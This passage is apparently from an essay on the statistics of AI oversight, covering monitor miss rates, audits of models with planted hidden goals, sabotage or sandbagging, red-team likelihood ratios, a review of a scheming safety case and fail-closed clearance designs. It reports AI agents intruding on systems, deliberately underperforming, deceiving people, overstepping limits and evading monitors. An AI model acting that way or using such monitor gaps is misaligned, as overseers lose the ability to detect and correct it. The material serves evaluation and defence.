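ln(1 − *m*) ≈ −*m* when *m* is small, so *m* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the rule of three, and it works well for more than about 30 cases. For 60 cases it gives 5%, and the exact figure is 4.9%. (This bound puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. A two-sided interval, like the one for 54 of 60, would reach 6.0%.)

The same reasoning applies to the four intrusions that Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts found again. Four cases are too few for the rule of three, so we need the exact formula. If the scan detects a share *d* of intrusions, it finds all four with probability *d*⁴, which is 5% when *d* is 0.47. Finding all four is therefore compatible with a scan that misses 53% of intrusions.

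Even this bound assumes that the four cases are a fair sample and that nobody adjusted the search until it found them. Anthropic knew about all four beforehand, and they all came from the same partner's exercises.

Anthropic also tested other safeguards on the known incidents. Claude Fable 5's classifiers for hacking would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and the classifiers that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two of them. Three incidents are too few to rank the two safeguards, because blocking two out of three is compatible with a detection rate anywhere from 9% to 99%.

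Counting runs instead of incidents would probably overstate the evidence. The four incidents comprised seven runs, and seven out of seven would raise the lower bound from 47% to 65%. But four of those runs attacked the same target in the same evaluation, so a scan that found one would probably find the others.

Planted cases raise the same problem when a team reuses them with small variations. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends reporting an effective sample size:

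effective size = *n* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*]

Here *n* is the number of trials, *k* is the number of trials per case, and *ρ* measures how similar the results for the same case are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If a team runs 12 cases five times each, for 60 trials, and *ρ* is 0.5, the effective size is 20. This isn't a real count, so the exact interval still has to use the original 60, but it shows that the interval is too narrow. As a rough guide, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 15% for 20 trials, compared with 5% for 60.

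*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, reports that no planted defect went from found to missed in its paired comparisons. The rule of three would put the rate of such errors below about 2.1%, but the paper does not present that figure as a bound on the actual error rate, because its trials reused the same few cases.

### What two checks both missed

Suppose one check finds 40 problems in a set of transcripts, a second finds 30, and 20 of these are the same.

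| | Second check found it | Second check missed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First check found it** | 20 | 20 |
| **First check missed it** | 10 | Unknown |

The second check found 20 of the 40 problems that the first had found, or half. If it also found half of all the problems, its 30 findings imply a total of 60. The two checks together saw 50 of them, so both missed about 10. A shortcut gives the same answer:

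missed by both = (found only by the first × found only by the second) ÷ found by both = (20 × 10) ÷ 20 = 10

Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases of a disease went unreported. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses a version that corrects for small numbers and provides an interval. For the figures above, it estimates a total of 59.5, with a 95% interval from about 50 to 70. The number that both checks missed could therefore be from almost none to about 20.

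The calculation assumes that the second check is just as likely to find a problem the first check missed as one it found. In practice, both checks often find the obvious problems and miss the subtle ones. Suppose there were 100 problems, and 40 of them left no trace that either check could recognise. The two checks could still produce the counts in the table from the other 60. The estimate would then be 60, and the checks would have missed 50 problems instead of the 10 that the estimate implies.

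Two AI monitors built on the same model could easily share a weakness, such as believing an agent's false claim that its target is simulated. Disease registers have the same problem. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reports that the hospital doctors who record a diagnosis in one French database are often also responsible for reporting it to the others. A case missing from one source is therefore more likely to be missing from the rest, which makes the estimated total number of cases too low. The review strongly recommends using at least three sources.

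Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured how large the error can be for AI agents. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions and kept the true count of actions, between 316 and 353 per run, in a separate ledger. Theodoro then simultaneously shut down the relays that carried two activity logs and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. The estimate from these two logs was on average 54 actions too low, and its 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. Both logs had lost many of the same records, so the remaining records overlapped heavily and made the logs appear more complete than they were.

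A third record solved most of the problem. It showed the state of the agent's environment at the end of the run and what the agent had sent out. It missed about 40% of the actions, mainly because later actions had overwritten or undone them, but the outage didn't affect it. When Theodoro compared this record with the two logs combined, the interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. (If the 23 other runs that Theodoro excluded for technical faults all count as failures, the figure is 269 of 300, or 90%.) A second check can therefore miss a lot and still be useful, as long as it misses things for different reasons than the first.

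The estimate doesn't show when this condition fails. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs lost an additional fifth of the actions that the end-state record couldn't show. The share of intervals containing the true count fell from about 95% to 19%, but the intervals were barely wider. Engineers therefore have to check the design of the logs for shared causes of failure. If the checks may miss the same actions, it is safest to treat the estimated total as a minimum.

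### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have used planted cases for decades. A system called threat image projection inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of passengers' bags, typically in 1% to 4% of them. When a screener presses the button to report a suspected threat, the system reveals whether it was a fake. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the fake, in case the bag also contains a real threat. EU rules require extra training for screeners who detect too few of the fakes.

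The fakes also help keep screeners alert, since people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. The same could be true of staff who read AI alerts and almost never see a real incident.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, compared how often screeners detected fake images with how often they detected real items in covert tests. The data covered about 1.2 million fake images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. The screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests, a lower rate than for the fake images. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who detects 90% of the fake images shouldn't be expected to detect 90% of real threats.

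But screeners who did better on the fakes also did better in the covert tests. Scoring one standard deviation higher on the fakes went with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. The fakes were therefore useful for comparing screeners with each other or over time, even though they made everyone look better than they were.

The 79% also depends on how hard the testers made the tests, so it isn't a pure measure of real performance. The odds of finding the item in the hardest tests were about an eighth of the odds in the easiest.

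The fakes became less informative as scores rose. In the first half-year, about 93 images per screener were enough to distinguish good screeners from poor ones with moderate reliability. In the last half-year it took 189, because most screeners were scoring near the top. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the stored images. The study recommends replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%. An AI company that keeps planting the same 60 cases could face the same problem, particularly if its developers tune the monitor on them.

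A covert test can also show whether the person who searches the bag by hand finds the threat, whereas a fake image tests only whether the screener sees it.

### Hidden problems in AI models

Since 2025, researchers have tested audits of AI models in a similar way. They train a problem into a model, then ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), several human teams investigated a model with a hidden goal. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* later gave the same task to an AI agent.

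Other studies varied what the auditors had to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) used models trained to sabotage Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), led by the UK's AI Security Institute, looked for models that hide their abilities during tests. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests.

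| Planted problem | Auditor | Detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One hidden goal | Four human teams | By 3 of 4 teams |
| The same hidden goal | AI agent | 13% of the time, or 42% when many agents pooled their findings |
| Ten unwanted behaviours | AI agent | 7 of 10 |
| Three open saboteurs | A person with an AI agent | 3 of 3 |
| Two hidden underperformers | A human team, in two phases | 1 of 2 in each phase |
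| 14 behaviours across 56 models | AI agent | 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat, 58.0% with the best tool |

Much of the variation comes from how well the models hid the problem. The three saboteurs were not trained to hide their behavior. Auditors caught all three and correctly cleared two normal models, and Treutlein and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's audit would probably notice if a current Claude model were openly sabotaging the company. But by the same calculation as for the four intrusions, catching three out of three is compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%.

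The underperforming models were much harder to find. A red team had trained them to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a secret trigger, so their wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. It also gave some of the models harmless quirks, such as too many double negatives, to mislead the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of five models correctly. They had flagged all three normal models and one of the two underperformers, and were confident that the other underperformer was the only model fit to deploy. In this small sample, a model the auditors cleared was more likely to be underperforming than one they flagged.

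In the second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct example restored an underperformer's full ability, which exposed the underperformer they had missed. But they became less sure about the one they had caught, and ended with two of five correct. The same training sometimes improved normal models too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding ability. Taylor and colleagues consider their sample too small to estimate detection rates, but the exercise was useful for showing which methods a determined opponent could defeat.

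*AuditBench* shows that the agent's success rate depends heavily on how researchers plant a problem. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in only 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had received stronger training against confessing. Each figure averages many runs on the same few models, so the number of runs greatly overstates how much independent evidence there is.

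The agent also sometimes failed even when it had the evidence. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and summaries available to the agent described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. In another case, a tool that reads a model's internal activity pointed to the format of programming-contest problems. This was closely related to the hidden behaviour, faking solutions to pass tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding. A test of the tools alone would have counted both cases as successes.

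### Whether planted cases are too easy

The main objection to all these tests is that planted problems may be easier to find than real ones. The airport results and some of the auditing studies support this objection. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model narrowly on one behaviour may leave clearer traces than a problem that develops gradually. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), auditors who could only converse with the models were much more successful with those that talked about their planted bias (a correlation of 0.79). A team could therefore get a high detection rate just by planting problems that the models talk about.

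The bias can also go the other way, because planted cases can be harder to catch than real ones. Taylor and colleagues' red team trained the underperformance directly into the models, so the models never had to reason about it in writing. A model that decided for itself to underperform might reveal its plan in its reasoning, which would make it easier to catch. But it might also resist the training that exposed the planted cases.

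Evaluators can plant cases in several ways and report each result separately, as *AuditBench* does. If a check catches 90% of one kind and 20% of another, and nobody knows which kind real problems resemble, an average would hide how uncertain the real catch rate is.

Another approach is to have someone try to defeat the check. According to *Covert Testing*, an archived page about US airport security, testers designed harder tests whenever officers began to catch the existing ones consistently. Real incidents are useful test cases too, but a company knows only about the ones somebody found, which may also be easier to detect than average.

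Teams can also measure how realistic their tests are. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real instructions, tools and code to build its tests from. Their measure of how well the tests passed for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the rate at which models cheated on the tasks didn't change significantly. But how realistic a test looks is separate from whether it is as hard to detect as the real thing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that screeners considered 34% of fake threat images unrealistic, for example because a bomb passed through the heel of a shoe or a gun lay in plain view on a purse. Yet in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz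 à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) measured the effect of such flaws and found that only threats lying at an odd angle were noticeably easier to spot. Removing that flaw from every image would have raised the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

If planted cases are easier than real ones, the measured miss rate is useful as a minimum. A check that misses 40% of easy cases is unlikely to do better on hard ones, so a bad result is more trustworthy than a good one. A team with a good result can adjust for the difference. For example, it might measure a 10% miss rate but think the check misses real problems twice as often. At a 20% miss rate, silence lowers a 50% suspicion to 17%, instead of 9%. If the team could accept 9% but not 17%, harder planted cases would help it more than a larger number of easy ones.

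## Drawing conclusions from an evaluation that finds no problem

Planted cases measure how often a check overlooks a problem that is there. But an evaluation can also find nothing because it ended before a rare problem turned up. If a tester sends a model 500 dangerous requests and gets 500 safe answers, the strength of that evidence for safety depends on how likely an unsafe model would be to fail at least once in 500 tries.

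### What zero failures are worth

Suppose the tester wants to decide between two possibilities. Either the model gives harmful answers at a worrying rate, *p*₁, or it gives them at an acceptable rate, *p*₀. If the trials are independent, a model with harm rate *p* gets through *n* of them without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is therefore:

LR(zero failures) = [(1 − *p*₁) ÷ (1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ

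In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur applies this formula to AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 adversarial prompts. Kaur compares each harm rate with half that rate, because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction.

| Harm rates compared | Likelihood ratio of 520 clean answers | A 50% suspicion becomes | Clean answers needed to halve the odds | Clean answers needed to cut the odds tenfold |
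| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 0.997 | 49.9% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

The same 520 clean answers are strong evidence in the top row and almost no evidence in the second. When the rates are small, the ratio is roughly *e*^(−*n*(*p*₁ − *p*₀)), so a problem ten times rarer takes ten times as many prompts to give equally strong evidence.

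The ratio is 0.77 partly because the two models being compared are similar. If the alternative is a model that never gives a harmful answer, the ratio falls to 0.59, and passing all 520 prompts lowers a 50% suspicion to 37%. That is still weak evidence, because a model that does harm once in 1,000 requests has a 59% chance of passing. Such a model would do harm about 1,000 times in a million real requests.

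When a problem is common, finding a single harmful answer can be evidence that the harm rate is lower than feared. At a 1% harm rate, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful answers, and at 0.5% they should produce two or three. If a tester sees exactly one, the formula gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.15 for the 1% rate against the 0.5% rate, which favors the lower rate. This reasoning applies only to how often the model does harm. One reproducible example is enough to show that the model can produce a certain output, and no number of clean answers can show that it can't.

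A tester can also report an upper bound without choosing two rates to compare. By the exact version of the rule of three, zero failures in 520 trials rule out harm rates above 0.57%, or one in 174, with 95% confidence. Kaur points out that any company with a clean result could publish such a bound at no cost.

Comparing two models' failure rates takes far more data than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. None of the eight well-known test suites Kaur looked at was that large, and the largest had 2,100 prompts.

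### When no test set is large enough

How far the odds need to fall depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than needlessly delaying a safe one, and before testing considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The regulator should approve the model only if the odds that it is unsafe fall to 1 to 100 or lower, so the clean result needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less. That takes 915 prompts for the 1% problem in the table, 9,204 for the 0.1% problem and 92,097 for the 0.01% problem.

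At some point the number exceeds any realistic budget. If *N* is the most trials anyone can afford, *r* is the acceptable rate divided by the worrying one, and *τ* is the likelihood ratio that the decision requires, the rarest problem a clean result can address has a rate of roughly:

*p*(min) ≈ −ln *τ* ÷ [*N* × (1 − *r*)]

With a budget of 100,000 trials and *r* = 0.5, a clean result from a passive test, which sends a fixed set of prompts regardless of the answers, can halve the odds only if the harm rate is at least 0.0014%, or about one in 72,000. This is true however varied the prompts are. Kaur doesn't claim that the rate of any particular danger is below that threshold, because hardly anyone has measured the rates.

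The 100,000 figure is based on an assumption about cost and would be higher with cheaper automated testing. But a budget ten times larger only makes the test useful for problems ten times rarer. The evaluator needs a different kind of evidence for problems rarer than that.

One way to make a test more informative without making it larger is to count something more common, such as by using a stricter grader that also flags borderline answers. This works only if unsafe models give borderline answers noticeably more often than safe ones do.

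### Probes that separate safe models from unsafe ones

Another option is to have a skilled tester adapt each prompt to the model's last answer, which may draw harmful output from an unsafe model most of the time. The same formula applies, with *p*₁ as the chance that the procedure draws harmful output from an unsafe model and *p*₀ as the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. The rates below are illustrative.

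| Procedure | Finds harm in an unsafe model | Finds harm in an acceptable model | Likelihood ratio if it finds nothing | A 50% suspicion becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% per prompt | 0.05% per prompt | 0.77 | 44% |
| One adaptive campaign | 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 10% |
| One adaptive campaign | 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 40% |
| Five adaptive campaigns | 90% each | 85% each | 0.13 | 12% |

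A single failed campaign at the rates in the second row provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean answers to fixed prompts at the rates in the first. The campaign in the third row succeeds just as often against unsafe models, but it also breaks nearly every acceptable one, so the tester learns little from its failure about whether the model is unsafe or acceptable. Developers often report only the attack success rate, which isn't enough to distinguish these two campaigns.

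Kaur warns that testers could easily misuse this method by counting prompts instead of campaigns. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous answer, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different tester or random seed and carrying nothing over.

To measure the first rate, the tester needs a model known to have the problem, which is a planted case on a larger scale. The second rate is harder to measure because someone has to establish that a comparison model is acceptable. If a tester can only say that the second rate is at most 40%, using 40% in the formula gives a cautious result. In the second row, that would raise the likelihood ratio from 0.11 to 0.17.

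### Similar prompts and unusual prompts

The formula assumes independent trials, but benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, which shrinks the effective sample size just as reusing planted cases does. If each template has 25 versions and the answers within a template have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts have an effective sample size of about 153. The likelihood ratio for a harm rate of 1% against 0.5% is then about 0.46 instead of 0.07, so finding no harm lowers a 50% suspicion that the rate is 1% to 32% instead of 7%.

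Sampling several answers to each prompt creates a similar problem. In its 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported four failures among 328 prompts. As Kaur points out, the company had sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in total, and Anthropic did not report how many of them were harmful. In one of the four cases, about half the answers were affected. Readers can therefore use the card to estimate how many prompts can cause a failure, but not how many answers are harmful, which is what users need to know.

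A clean result also applies only to requests like those in the test. A model that refuses every dangerous request in English but answers them in Welsh would pass a test given only in English. Kaur compared prompts from the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries.

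This comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because the real queries came mostly from ordinary users, and a benchmark of attacks should differ from ordinary use. The benchmark may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check it against.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. It may sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse than it could, for example because a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. A model can easily fail on purpose, but it can't solve a problem that is beyond it except by luck, by cheating or by having seen the answer. A test score therefore shows the least that a model can do, and a model that fails every task may still be able to do them.

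Adding questions to an evaluation doesn't rule out deliberate failure, because a model that decides to fail can fail all of them. Suppose a test reveals a dangerous ability in 95% of the models that have it and try their best, and a capable model has a 30% chance of deliberately failing. The chance that a capable model fails the test is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 33.5%. If incapable models always fail, a failed test lowers a 50% probability that the model has the ability to 25%. Even a test that detected the ability in every capable model that tried its best would lower it only to 23%. With the original test, reducing the chance of deliberate failure to 5% would lower it to 9%.

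Adding random noise to a model's weights sometimes exposes deliberate underperformance, because the noise may disrupt the concealment and raise the score. Further training on correct answers can also restore a hidden ability, as it did in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing exercise. Neither method works every time, so the evaluator still has to estimate how often a capable model would go undetected by both.

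In the most extreme case, a model copies a weaker model's answers exactly. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that nobody who sees only the answers can then tell the two models apart. This is almost true by definition, but it means that anyone who argues from test behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the model cooperated.

The proof shows that a model that can make all the distinctions a weaker model makes could in principle copy it perfectly, but not that a real model could work out how the weaker one would answer every question. An imperfect copy may leave patterns that an evaluator can find, although an unusual pattern of errors doesn't prove concealment.

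Models that recognise a test sometimes act less safely, according to a finding relayed in a reader's comment on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. In one case, a model concluded that it was being tested on its ability to deceive and ought to pass. An evaluator who sees signs of evaluation awareness therefore can't adjust every result in the same direction.

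### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In May 2025, Google DeepMind published one about scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. It claimed that a model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned".

The argument was that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro had neither. It therefore depended on the assumption that the model did poorly on the tests because it lacked these abilities.

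In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument over three months. They praised its clarity and Google DeepMind's decision to publish the tests, but found that the argument didn't justify its conclusion.

Some of the reviewers' objections concern how much separate evidence the tests provided. Nine of the 11 situational-awareness tests checked essentially the same thing: whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Suppose a capable model has an even chance of revealing itself in each distinct test, and an incapable model always fails. Failing 11 distinct tests would then be 1/2,048 as likely for a capable model as for an incapable one, while failing three would be 1/8 as likely.

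The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. In another, which tested whether models could steer people towards bad decisions, the models succeeded without being detected 35% to 56% of the time.

The reviewers also objected that the safety case didn't rule out deliberate underperformance. Google DeepMind had listed this problem itself, but the case still treated the results as reliable. The tests recorded only what the model did, so they couldn't distinguish a model that was unaware of its situation from one that was aware and chose not to act. They also mostly ran the model alone in single sessions, whereas a deployed agent may have extra tools and memory that builds up over time.

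A separate objection was that severe harm may not require much stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a software error caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. These examples count against Google DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm. They are weaker evidence about whether a model could carry out a deliberate plan without hiding it.

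Barrett and colleagues concluded that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on the tested tasks, and weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. They chose not to report numerical likelihood ratios because the inputs were too subjective and the tests overlapped.

They judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, though they couldn't establish whether Google had used it to make one or meant it as research. For systems that could cause severe harm, they cite a typical target of one failure in a billion. By the rule of three, supporting that target through testing alone would take three billion trials without a failure, which no AI developer could provide. This is a good reason to combine tests with other evidence, but it doesn't show that Google DeepMind's tests were unusually poor.

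Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and was able to comment on a draft. It doesn't appear to have published a reply. Ten days before the review's date, the company issued version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which takes a more cautious approach to the same two abilities. A model reaches the framework's threshold when, without extra safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google then has to assess the remaining risk periodically. Under this wording, an inconclusive test is a reason to take precautions.

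The assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon also has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

### Limits of probes and audits

Looking inside a model avoids some of the problems of relying on its behaviour, but it can also miss a real difference. Suppose researchers use a probe, a program that reads a model's internal activity, to test whether the model distinguishes real targets from simulated ones, and they get the same reading for both. The model may represent the two in the same way, or it may represent them differently and the probe may discard the difference, just as a thermometer that shows whole degrees reads 20 at both 19.8 and 20.3.

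Mahran generalizes this. A probe computes its reading from the model's internal state, so different readings prove that the states differ. But identical readings prove that the states are the same only if the probe never gives the same reading for two different states that the model can produce. A probe that reduces thousands of numbers to a single score must give many different states the same score.

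A probe's failure to find a distinction in a model can be evidence, though not proof, that the model doesn't make it. If a probe finds the distinction in 80% of models that are known to make it, and never finds it in models that don't, a negative result is one-fifth as likely from a model that makes the distinction as from one that doesn't (a likelihood ratio of 0.2). Estimating these rates is difficult because it requires enough models whose internal distinctions are already known.

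*Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) describes a case where even this kind of calibration would fail. An AI agent proposes a new rule for who can access a system, and the rule passes every check on stored requests. In one possible future the rule stays safe, but in another, different people start using a sensitive route after it takes effect, and it harms a small group of them. The audit produces the same records in both futures, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

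No method of analysing those records can therefore make the right decision in both futures. Suppose a method approves the change with probability *p*, blocks it with probability *q* and declines to decide with probability *r*. These probabilities are the same in both futures because the records are the same. The error rate is *p* in the harmful future, where approving is wrong, and *q* in the safe one, where blocking is wrong. Since *p* + *q* = 1 − *r*, the larger error rate is at least (1 − *r*) ÷ 2. A method that declines to decide 20% of the time is wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the futures.

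Behera and Payal built 272 pairs of simulated deployments like this, and nine decision rules made identical choices within every pair. They then tried a monitor that collects harm reports from each group of users after the change. It approves the change only when the plausible harm rate for every group is below a limit, and blocks it when any group's rate is clearly above the limit. Otherwise it returns "cannot determine", or "unsupported" if the evaluators know the data are biased or conditions have changed.

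With 20,000 attempted observations for each deployment, the monitor classified all 272 pairs correctly. In a harder experiment, it met the required accuracy within 20,000 observations in only four of 18 settings. It stayed undecided longer when the affected group was small, the harm rate was close to the limit, or half the outcomes were missing.

The simulations were designed to produce identical records, so they don't measure how often real audits have this problem. But they show that analyzing old records more carefully is sometimes useless, and that an auditor needs to ask what could change after approval. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every audit finding state its assumptions and expire automatically when one stops being true.

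### When missing evidence should count

Some clean results still deserve weight despite these limits. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust.

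METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists "noteworthy absences of evidence" among the grounds for its findings about what agents could do and might attempt. For example, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The report doesn't explain what makes an absence noteworthy, but readers can consider how likely METR would have been to hear of such a case if one had occurred.

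This absence deserves some weight. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and some companies reported incidents privately. METR also learned of plenty of other bad behaviour, and found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks. The channels through which METR would have learned of a power-seeking agent were therefore evidently working for other incidents.

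The comparison is imperfect because an agent seeking power would have more reason to hide than one taking a shortcut. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting in place of an AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But METR says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes, and models at the time did rely on written reasoning for hard tasks.

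Companies could also filter what METR published by withdrawing from the assessment without any announcement or by redacting non-public information. METR discloses these limits and says it sometimes held back unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

Some incidents didn't reach METR because nobody had found them yet. The January intrusion by an early Claude Opus 4.6, for example, came before METR's assessment, but Anthropic discovered it only months afterwards. The intrusion wasn't an attempt to gain long-term power, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement, but it does mean that a serious incident was less likely to reach METR than it must have seemed.

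Suppose a reader thought there was a 20% chance that agents at these companies were already seeking long-term power, and a 60% chance that METR would have heard about it if they were. Hearing nothing would then have a likelihood ratio of about 0.4 and lower the reader's estimate from 20% to 9%. If METR had only a 20% chance of hearing about it, the ratio would be 0.8 and the estimate would fall to 17%. METR was right to count the absence of reports as evidence in either case, but only the 60% chance of hearing would justify giving it much weight.

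An absence of evidence is therefore a sound argument that nothing happened if the person making it can say who was looking, what they would have seen, and why their report would have arrived. The argument is stronger for large events. A rogue deployment that used thousands of chips for a month would show up in somebody's budget, but one that ran for an hour might not.

### A form for reporting a clean result

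Most published results leave out the numbers that a reader needs for these calculations. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. A short reporting form would fix most of these omissions. The example form is for a hypothetical test of whether a coding agent tries to leave its sandbox.

| Question | Example answer |
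| --- | --- |
| What problem did the evaluators look for? | Any attempt to reach a system outside the sandbox |
| What did they examine? | Complete transcripts of 2,000 unrelated coding tasks, one run each |
| What did they not examine? | Runs longer than two hours, and agents with access to email |
| What is the measured miss rate? | 10% (6 of 60 planted attempts), with a 95% interval of 3.8% to 20.5% |
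| What did they find? | No attempts |
| What is the largest problem rate still compatible with this? | About 0.19%, or one run in 530 |
| Could the agent have behaved differently because it was a test? | Not measured |
| When does the result lapse? | When the model, its tools or the monitor changes |

The highest attempt rate consistent with this result has to account for attempts the monitor missed. With no attempts detected in 2,000 runs, the rule of three gives a rate of detected attempts of at most about 0.15%. The planted cases are consistent with the monitor catching as few as 79.5% of attempts, so the true rate could be as high as 0.15% ÷ 0.795, or about 0.19%.

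The form should end with one of three verdicts:

- **Found:** the evaluators confirmed at least one case.
- **Not found at stated power:** they found no case, and the largest compatible rate is low enough for the decision.
- **Cannot determine:** they found no case, but the largest compatible rate is too high, or they don't know the coverage or the miss rate well enough to calculate it.

The evaluators should decide what rate is low enough before they run the test. If the company in the example can tolerate one escape attempt in 100 runs, the verdict is "not found at stated power". If it can tolerate only one in 10,000, the verdict from the same data is "cannot determine", and the company would need about 38,000 clean runs to change that verdict.

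A "cannot determine" verdict should also include the reason. More runs would help if the test was too small, but not if the agent may have recognised the test or if the danger depends on something that will change after release.

A company might be tempted to summarise the example like this:

> Our evaluation confirms that the agent does not try to escape its sandbox.

The evidence supports a longer sentence or two:

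> We found no escape attempts in 2,000 coding tasks, using a monitor that caught 54 of 60 planted attempts. If the agent behaves the same way outside tests, it could still attempt an escape in up to about one in 530 similar tasks. We did not test runs longer than two hours or agents with access to email.

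## Designing signals that fail closed

An evaluator can write "cannot determine" when a test is too weak to support a decision. Automated systems make thousands of decisions without an evaluator, so engineers have to build in the same caution. Railways, fire alarms and email already use designs that make a broken or missing check visible, and most of these designs have a counterpart in AI oversight. Failing closed keeps people from mistaking a check that didn't run for one that found nothing, but it doesn't make the check better at recognising problems.

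### Requiring clearance before acting

In the early 1870s, the American engineer William Robinson built an automatic railway signal. His first version received power only when a train was on the track, and without power it showed that the line was clear. A broken wire also cut the power, so the signal could show that the line was clear when a train was on it.

Robinson reversed the arrangement in 1872. In his design, a battery at one end of a stretch of track sends a small current along the rails to a relay, an electrically operated switch, at the other end. The current holds the relay in the "clear" position. When a train enters the stretch, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the current, so the relay drops and the signal turns to danger. A dead battery, a broken wire or a broken rail has the same effect.

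The design can still fail if something keeps the current flowing when it shouldn't. Rust, sand or fallen leaves can insulate a train's wheels from the rails, which leaves the signal at clear. In 1995, saboteurs derailed a train near Palo Verde, Arizona, after wiring the displaced rails together so that the circuit stayed complete. A clearance therefore has to be hard to forge or to produce by accident.

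In a fail-closed design, an AI agent can't take an action that could do lasting harm, such as sending money or deleting files, until a monitor has examined the action and signed a clearance. The clearance should include a hash of the action so that the agent can't reuse it for a different action.

cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide* documents something close to this, a plugin that sends an agent's messages and tool calls to a security scanner. If a scan of a tool call fails, the plugin blocks the call by default. The plugin also has a mode in which the model decides whether to request a scan, and it rejects any configuration that combines this mode with failing closed. If the model skips the scan during an outage, no scan fails, so nothing triggers the block. A rule that required a clearance for every action would stop the agent in both situations.

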